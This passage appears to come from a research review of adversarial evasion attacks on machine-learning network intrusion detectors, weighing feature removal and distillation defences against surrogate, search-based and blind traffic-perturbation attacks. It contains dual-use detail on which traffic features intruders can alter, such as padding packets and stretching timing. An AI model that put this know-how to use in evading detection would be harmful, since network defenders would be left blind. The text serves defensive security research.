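Adversarial training came close to the same result, with the query attack succeeding 0.81% of the time and the optimisation attack 3.89%. Generating the training samples took 40 to 44 minutes for each attack, whereas masking needed no retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks included in it, while removal works against any attack. Removal has that advantage only if the scores identify every feature an attacker can change.

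Even a few mistakes could matter, because Sheatsley and colleagues fooled intrusion detectors half the time by changing five randomly chosen features. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that these attacks edited records rather than traffic, and that their own defence would probably leave an intruder with fewer than five changeable features. Both points are reasonable, but fewer than five isn't necessarily safe, because the success of a small change depends on how much weight the detector gives to the remaining features.

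### Removing the features that gradients move

In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues used FGSM to decide which features to remove. Using 50,000 flows from CIC-IDS2017, they trained a classifier to separate benign traffic from a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target. The classifier labelled all the unaltered test flows correctly, but FGSM cut its accuracy to 58.57%, not much better than guessing on this nearly balanced set. They then removed the feature that FGSM had changed most, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

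In the best result, accuracy under attack rose to 78.63% without falling on unaltered flows. The standard deviations over five splits of the data were large, at 15.03 points before removal and 8.23 after. With an attack budget of $\epsilon = 0.05$, cutting the detector to about 50 features was enough to cancel the effect of the attack. At 0.10 it had to be cut to about 20, and at 0.15 even that did not fully cancel the effect.

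It isn't clear what this procedure selects for. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so the size of a feature's change should be a poor guide to how vulnerable that feature is. The differences may come from zero gradients, limits on a feature's range, or increases and decreases that cancel out in an average. The ranking also doesn't account for what an intruder can do to traffic. FGSM can alter a destination port as easily as a duration, and McCarthy and colleagues say that future attacks should restrict which features may change.

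A separate experiment in the paper shows that robustness to FGSM can offer little protection against an intruder. The researchers added features in order of importance to the classifier and found a promising compromise at 20 features, with about 85% accuracy on unaltered flows. The first is the total length of the forward packets, and the others include the length of the longest forward packet and several measures of the time between packets. A real attacker could change all of these by padding packets and waiting between them.

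The same experiment also shows why accuracy under attack can be misleading. With fewer than five features, the classifier was wrong about 40% of the time even without an attack. Accuracy could then rise under FGSM, because the attack is designed to reverse the classifier's answer and sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

All these results come from one type of attack traffic in the original CIC-IDS2017 release, which has faulty flows and labels. They are weaker evidence than the traffic-based tests on Kitsune.

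### Weighing accuracy against ease of evasion

The methods so far choose features by vulnerability and check detection afterwards. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* instead chooses features to maximise $G + \lambda S$, where $G$ measures detection and $S$ measures how hard the detector is to evade. If $S$ is the average number of changes an attacker needs, counting only changes a real attacker can make, then a detector without manipulable features has an infinite $S$, because no permitted change evades it. Removing every manipulable feature is therefore the extreme case of this approach.

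With a finite limit on $S$, the defender can keep a manipulable feature if it improves detection enough. This might have been worthwhile in Apruzzese and colleagues' experiment. Most of the lost precision may have come from one of the four removed features, and restoring it would still have kept the other three out of the attacker's reach. Because they removed all four together, we can't tell from their results how much each one mattered.

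The theory also evaluates the classifier as a whole, whereas adversarial feature reduction and the perturb-ability score rate features one at a time. Two features might be harmless separately but allow evasion when the attacker changes both. A search over sets of features can detect this, but it requires training and attacking many classifiers, and the accuracy of its estimate of $S$ depends on the attack used.

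### When the attacker changes the attack

Scores based on a simulated attack depend on what that attack can do. Han and colleagues' attack preserves the original packets and their order, so it reveals little about features that change when packets are split or reordered. Other published attacks split and reorder packets, so a defender could keep a feature that is vulnerable to them because the simulated attack never changed it.

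The attacker can also move on to the features that remain. After the reduction, Kitsune still had 80% of its features, all statistics about the same packet sizes, counts and times. An attacker who knew which features were gone could generate new targets using the rest and search again. Han and colleagues do not report such a test. The defender could score and delete features again until the new attack fails, but each round would remove more of the information the detector needs.

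Scores based on network rules need no simulation, but they rely on assumptions about who controls the connection. The perturb-ability score treats the destination address as safe because changing it would send the attack to the wrong place. This is true of a flood aimed at a particular victim, but a bot only needs to reach its owner, who can rent a server in another region and use another port.

The score has the same problem with replies, because it treats a feature of the incoming traffic as beyond the attacker's control unless it depends on the outgoing traffic. But a botnet's owner controls both ends, and Apruzzese and colleagues included incoming bytes among the values their attacker could increase. A defender would therefore need different scores for bots and for attacks on servers that the intruder doesn't control.

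Future attacks might also be detectable only through the deleted features. Han and colleagues point out that detectors that don't inspect packet contents are best suited to attacks that involve large volumes or many repetitions, such as floods, scans and password guessing. Feature-removal methods tend to delete durations, byte counts and packet rates, which are the direct signs of volume.

Testing on known attacks may not reveal this loss, because the F1-score stays high as long as the remaining features separate the attack types in the dataset. Suppose an intruder later copies a company's files to an ordinary cloud service over an ordinary port. This session might differ from a harmless one only in how long it lasts and how much data it sends out. A detector without those two features would receive identical inputs for both sessions, so no amount of training data would let it distinguish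 them.

Whether an attacker can change a feature also depends on the attack. A bot can slow its traffic and lose almost nothing, but a flood that slows down does less harm. When Han and colleagues altered a distributed denial-of-service attack to evade detection, its bandwidth fell from 107 to 68 megabits per second. A defender who runs separate detectors for different threats, as Apruzzese and colleagues did for botnet families, could remove the packet rate from the bot detector and keep it in the flood detector.

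The defender could also keep a feature that an attacker can change, but limit how the attacker can exploit it. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a method by Chen and colleagues that trains ensembles of decision trees to account for how hard each change is for the attacker, and it can treat increases and decreases differently. This would suit outgoing bytes in the file-theft example. The intruder can raise the number by sending junk, but can lower it only by compressing the files, dividing them among several connections or stealing less.

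## Evasion through real traffic, without access to the model

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can read the detector's gradients, set its input features directly, or both. Supporters of distillation and feature reduction can reply that these attacks prove little, because an intruder on a real network can do neither. This reply has some merit, but it also undermines any defence that works by hiding gradients, since hiding them does not hinder an intruder who never uses them.

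### The case that the attacks are unrealistic

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write that abundant real-world evidence suggests actual attackers use simple tactics, unlike the powerful attacks in research papers. According to a later paper on intrusion detection, they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. However, two of their case studies concern phishing webpages, so the argument applies to network traffic partly by analogy. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, since an intruder who evades a detector leaves no alert to investigate.

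The later paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026, draft), reviews attacks published since 2022 and sets out the conditions an attacker would have to meet. To edit the features directly, an outsider would need access to the numbers that pass between the flow program and the model. Most research on evading intrusion detectors assumes this access. To alter packets usefully, the attacker would have to know or guess which features the detector uses and how it rescales them.

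Learning from the detector's output is difficult too, because alerts go to the defender's staff, not the sender. Some papers assume an attacker who has broken into the detection system and can read its output. elShehaby and Matrawy object that someone with that much access could test changes by trial and error and would not need gradients. The 2019 paper on the distilled random forest dismissed Carlini and Wagner's attack on similar grounds, arguing that an intruder with complete control of the detector would do something more destructive than alter traffic.

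An attacker's knowledge can also go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy retrained three detectors daily on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, without adversarial training, and attacked them with current and old gradients. PGD with current gradients cut a neural network's detection rate from 1.00 to 0.50. The rate was 0.90 with gradients one day old and 0.86 with gradients two days old. A linear support vector machine's detection rate fell from 1.00 to zero with current gradients, but gradients one day old had no effect on it.

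The support vector machine's complete recovery may not be typical. Suppose $w_j$ is the weight that a linear detector gives to feature $j$ before retraining, and $w'_j$ is the weight afterwards. An attack that uses the old gradients lowers the new margin by

$$\epsilon \sum_j w'_j \operatorname{sign}(w_j)$$

If retraining hardly changes the weights, an attack using old gradients should work almost as well as a fresh one. Here the attack went from total success to none, so retraining must have changed the weights or the margins a great deal. The staged attacks in this dataset differ from day to day, which could explain the change. On a network with steadier traffic, old gradients might stay useful longer.

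### Why hidden gradients don't stop this attacker

If the reply is right, defensive distillation stops almost no real attackers. An attacker who has the network's parameters can rescale the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did. Without the parameters, an attacker never computes the detector's gradients, so it doesn't matter whether they are zero. Gradient masking works best against someone who has full access to the network but runs a standard attack such as FGSM without adapting it, and the reply dismisses this kind of attacker as unrealistic.

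elShehaby and Matrawy accept similar reasoning about retraining. They expect that it would not stop random changes to traffic, because these don't rely on gradients. The same should be true of distillation. They also complain that research on impractical attacks encourages expensive defences that real detectors might not need. Training a second network to resist a white-box attack could be one of them.

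Distillation could still help if it moved the decision boundary further from malicious traffic, and a test that doesn't use gradients would show that benefit. Such tests on images showed little benefit. The objection that distillation hides gradients does not apply to the distilled random forest, which has no useful gradient, and the forest did better on alterations that the researchers had fixed in advance.

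The reply mainly weakens the evidence for feature reduction. The finding that network flow detectors with about 30 inputs were harder to fool than those with 123 comes from white-box attacks on the feature vector. A detector that resists a white-box attacker is sure to resist a weaker one only if the white-box attacker can make every change that the weaker one can. In the earlier example, FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$ could change a duration by only six seconds, whereas a bot's owner, who knows much less about the model, can easily make the bot wait an extra minute.

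Attackers can also search for evasive records without using gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) used a swarm-based search, a genetic algorithm and a neural network that generates altered records. These methods fooled eleven models and an ensemble. The paper doesn't describe any of these targets as defended, so the effect on a distilled or reduced-feature detector is an inference.

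### From features back to packets

The stronger part of the reply is that an attacker who knows which feature values would evade the detector must still produce real traffic with those values. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Feature extraction has no inverse because it discards information. In the ten-packet bot example, the first and last packets determine the duration. The eight packets between them could arrive at many different times without changing the duration, the total bytes or the packet rate, so many packet sequences give the same record. There are also records that no packet sequence can produce. Han and colleagues add that the extraction isn't differentiable. With PCA, an attacker can carry the gradient back to the original features by multiplying it by a matrix, but no such calculation carries it from the features back to the packets.

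Dependencies between features create a further problem, because changing one feature often forces changes in others. Following earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues, elShehaby and Matrawy call these other features side-effect features. The forced changes don't have to follow the gradient, so they can help or harm the attacker.

Suppose a simple detector lowers its malicious score by 0.1 for each second of duration and by 0.6 for each packet per second. An attacker following its gradient would increase both. If a bot stretches its connection from 4 seconds to 10 without sending more packets, the longer duration lowers the score by 0.6, but the packet rate falls from 2.5 to 1 per second, which raises the score by 0.9. The flow's malicious score therefore rises by 0.3. To keep the original packet rate, the bot would have to send 15 extra packets, and these would change other features that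 a more realistic detector might use.

An attacker can't usefully change some feature values. A yes-or-no feature that is already 1 can't go higher, and an attacker can't use a protocol number that the receiver doesn't recognise. The receiver discards packets with faulty headers, so they have no effect. If the harmful part of an attack is in the packet's contents, as in a malicious database command, changing those contents may stop the attack from working.

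An earlier attack on Kitsune, the detector that monitors running statistics of packet sizes, counts and times, altered those statistics directly instead of sending real packets. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) fooled Kitsune's neural networks by changing an average of only 1.38 of a packet's more than 100 features. They acknowledge that a real attacker would first have to get past the feature extractor. Many of the statistics describe the same packets over different periods, so a real delay would usually change many of them at once. The result doesn't show that real packets could produce the same alteration. The attack also targeted the standard Kitsune model, which was neither distilled nor reduced.

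### Han and colleagues' search through traffic

Han and colleagues avoid the inverse problem by using feature extraction only in the normal direction, from traffic to features. Their method proposes a change to the traffic, calculates the resulting features and checks whether they are closer to a target that looks benign.

The attacker doesn't know the detector's model and never sees its verdicts. The attacker collects benign traffic and trains two neural networks against each other. The first learns to alter malicious feature vectors so that they look benign but stay close to the originals. The second learns to distinguish these altered vectors from the benign traffic, and acts as a surrogate for the real detector.

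In simplified form, the attack solves two problems in turn:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f'} \lVert f' - E'(t)\rVert \quad \text{subject to } C'(f') < h$$

$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_{t' \in M(t)} \lVert E'(t') - f^*\rVert$$

Here $t$ is the original traffic, $E'$ is the attacker's version of the feature extractor, $C'$ is the surrogate's malicious score, and $h$ is the alarm threshold. The set $M(t)$ contains the changes that should preserve the attack's function. The target $f^*$ doesn't have to match any possible traffic, because it only guides the search.

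The second step uses particle swarm optimisation, which improves a group of candidate changes by moving each towards the best results found so far. The candidates adjust timing and add packets, but keep all the original packets in order. Finding nearby targets is useful because more distant feature vectors generally take more extra time and packets to reach. In a separate test, which counted only searches that had come reasonably close to their targets, the distance between feature vectors had a correlation of 0.87 with the extra time and packets needed.

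The researchers tested the attack on six kinds of malicious traffic, three from Kitsune's own dataset and three from CIC-IDS2017. In the main results, the attacker could add up to half as many packets as the original traffic contained and take up to five times as long. The table gives the share of originally detected malicious packets that evaded Kitsune, broken down by how many of its features the attacker knew.

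| Traffic | No features known | Half known | Three quarters known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 83.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Malformed requests (fuzzing) | 82.7% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Denial of service using a device-discovery protocol | 53.2% | 68.8% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| Port scan | 35.6% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 97.7% |
| Password guessing | 49.5% | 52.4% | 60.1% | 71.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 33.1% | 41.2% | 50.5% | 55.9% |

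The paper's main result, evasion above 97% in half the cases, requires the attacker to know all the features the detector uses. Evasion averages about 84% across the six kinds of traffic with that knowledge and 56% without it. The 56% is high for an attacker who knows neither the model nor its exact inputs, though this attacker still starts from a good guess, because the surrogate uses features common in other detectors. A smaller budget, with a fifth as many extra packets and twice the original time, usually reduced evasion by 20 to 30 percentage points.

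Detectors that used flow features were harder to evade than Kitsune on the same traffic. Han and colleagues tested six models on botnet and distributed denial-of-service traffic, using either Kitsune's features or flow features from CICFlowMeter. With Kitsune's features, the other five models were harder to evade than Kitsune's own model on botnet traffic, but three of them were easier to evade on distributed denial-of-service traffic, with evasion rates of 70% to 80%. With flow features, the evasion rate was 26% to 50% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and traffic type, and 85% in the other. The flow-feature results are a better guide than the 97% for the detectors that distillation and feature reduction usually aim to protect.

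The surrogate attack also beat an earlier white-box method for altering traffic in every comparison. This suggests, by Athalye and colleagues' test for gradient masking, that the white-box method searched poorly. It did worst against isolation forests, which flag samples that random splits can separate easily. A forest's score changes in steps, which gives such a search little guidance. The white-box method evaded the forests 0% to 13% of the time, compared with 18% to 37% for the surrogate attack.

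### Whether the altered traffic still works

elShehaby and Matrawy say that existing attacks on packets lack tests of whether the traffic remains malicious. Han and colleagues are an exception, since they replayed the original and altered traffic in simulated networks. The altered botnet traffic still made 8,500 scans and found the same eight devices, but took 2.36 seconds instead of 0.80. The port scan still found three open ports in 26.9 seconds instead of 6.6, and the password attack made the same 60 guesses in 11.3 seconds instead of 2.8.

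They could measure the final effect for only two of the six kinds of traffic. For example, they didn't know the correct password for the server under attack, so they inferred that the attack still worked because the altered traffic still contained every guess. This inference is reasonable for password guessing but weaker for denial of service, where the attack depends on speed and the altered traffic used over a third less bandwidth.

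The tests also leave out some practical difficulties. The method alters recorded traffic offline, and the researchers then replay it, whereas a bot would have to make the changes while it runs. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate category of "host-space" perturbations, named after the machines at the ends of a connection. The benign traffic used to train the surrogate also came from the same datasets as the detector's. An outsider might have to collect traffic from a different network, which could produce less useful targets.

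Han and colleagues' targets included reduced-feature versions of Kitsune. Removing the most exploitable fifth of the features cut evasion by more than half in most cases, although the attacker did not adapt to the reduction. They did not test a distilled detector. Kitsune's networks reproduce their inputs rather than assign class probabilities, so the original form of defensive distillation would not apply to them.

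Distillation could be applied to the ordinary neural classifier in the experiment, which the attack evaded 39% to 51% of the time. It would not change the attacker's calculations, because the attack uses neither the classifier's gradients nor its output. Evasion should therefore fall only if distillation moves the decision boundary. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the experiment did not measure it.

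### The 2026 attack on IoT detectors

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, March 2026) describes a simpler attack that also relies on a substitute model and transfer. It targets detectors for the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes connected sensors, appliances and industrial equipment. The attack gradually moves a malicious flow towards the average benign flow until the substitute classifies it as benign. It is designed to change as few values as possible, and it limits each to a plausible range.

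The detectors use 13 features, and the attacker directly changes only three of them: the duration, the outgoing packets and the outgoing bytes. Five others, including the total bytes and the packet rates, depend on these three. The attacker can therefore affect eight of the 13, so a short feature list isn't necessarily safe.

Debicha and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a single decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost for both the attacker and the defender. XGBoost combines many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. Each detector scored above 90% for precision, detection rate and F1 on unaltered flows. The table shows the detectors' average detection rates after the attack.

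| Defender's model | Nearest-neighbour substitute | Random forest substitute | Decision tree substitute | XGBoost substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 49% | 47% | 50% | 51% |
| Random forest | 56% | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| Decision tree | 55% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| XGBoost | 69% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

Knowing the defender's type of model helped the attacker little. The average detection rate was 53% when both used the same type and 55% when they used different types. This may be because the attack works mainly by making flows resemble normal traffic, which should fool many kinds of model. If so, hiding the detector's algorithm would offer little protection.

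Some results were much worse than these averages. On the BoT-IoT dataset, XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial of service fell from 100% to 14%. On the other dataset, ToN-IoT, every model's detection rate for backdoors, which give an intruder hidden access, fell from over 90% to under 10%. The average changes in duration were small, about one second or less for most kinds of attack.

However, the attacker had an unrealistic advantage. The threat model describes an outsider who builds a similar network and records its traffic. But the researchers gave half of each dataset to the attacker and half to the defender, so both had traffic from the same network, with the same features and labels. elShehaby and Matrawy criticise an earlier attack by Debicha and other colleagues for this, arguing that an intruder could hardly collect so much labelled data by listening to network traffic.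 A fairer test would train the substitute on one network and attack a detector trained on another.

The 2026 study also describes its method as altering real traffic, but the procedure it reports changes values in flow records. The range limits and recalculated features make the records more believable. However, Debicha and colleagues do not report replaying the attacks to show that they still work, so their evidence on this point is weaker than Han and colleagues'.

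None of the targets was a distilled model or a reduced version of a larger detector. Removing all eight affected features would necessarily block this attack, but the study doesn't show whether the remaining five (incoming packets, incoming bytes, protocol and two port numbers) could detect anything useful. The attack's effect on a distilled random forest is also unknown. Because the substitute attack worked against ordinary forests and needs no gradients, it would be a much better test of the distilled forest than Carlini and Wagner's attack on logits.

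The study proposes a different defence, a set of 13 small detectors that each check one feature for signs of tampering. The better of two ways to combine their outputs raised average detection to between 63% and 74%. But Debicha and colleagues trained these detectors on examples of the same attack and did not test them against an attacker who knew about them.

### Blind changes

The least demanding attack uses no model, not even a substitute. elShehaby and Matrawy consider blind changes to traffic the most practical kind of evasion because such changes are simple and require no feedback. But the attacker can't tell whether a change will help.

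Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, tested such changes on detectors affected by concept drift, where traffic has changed since training. Some changes lowered the detection rate further, while others made attacks easier to detect. As in the example of the slower bot, a blind change can move a flow towards values that the detector associates with attacks.

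Han and colleagues compared their own attack with two random methods, one that spread packets out in time and one that duplicated some of the traffic. They tested both methods on two kinds of traffic, with two feature sets and six models, which gave 48 results. In 28 of these, fewer than 5% of the malicious packets evaded detection, including 11 in which none did. The highest evasion rate was 63%, against Kitsune on botnet traffic. Their own attack reached 99% in the same test, so the surrogate and the search clearly help.

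elShehaby and Matrawy tested their perturb-ability score with random padding, which was just as inconsistent. The padding failed in most tests even when the detectors used all their features, and it never succeeded against the reduced-feature detectors. This result supports removing manipulable features as a defence against an intruder who has no access to the model, though only for this one kind of change.

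Blind changes have looked more powerful in tests on flow records. The fixed increases on the CTU-13 botnet data cut the undistilled forest's detection rate from 97% to 26%, while the distilled forest still detected 52%. That experiment is the main evidence on blind changes against a distilled detector, although some of its records probably couldn't come from real traffic. None of these blind tests included a distilled neural network, so the conclusion that distillation wouldn't prevent this kind of evasion is an inference.

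The value of an unreliable attack depends on what the intruder wants. Someone trying to enter one well-defended company may have only one chance and can't risk a change that makes detection more likely. Someone who spreads the same malware to thousands of networks can accept failure on most of them. If a change evades the detector on one network in five, it still works on hundreds of them, and the attacker can use it without knowing why it works.
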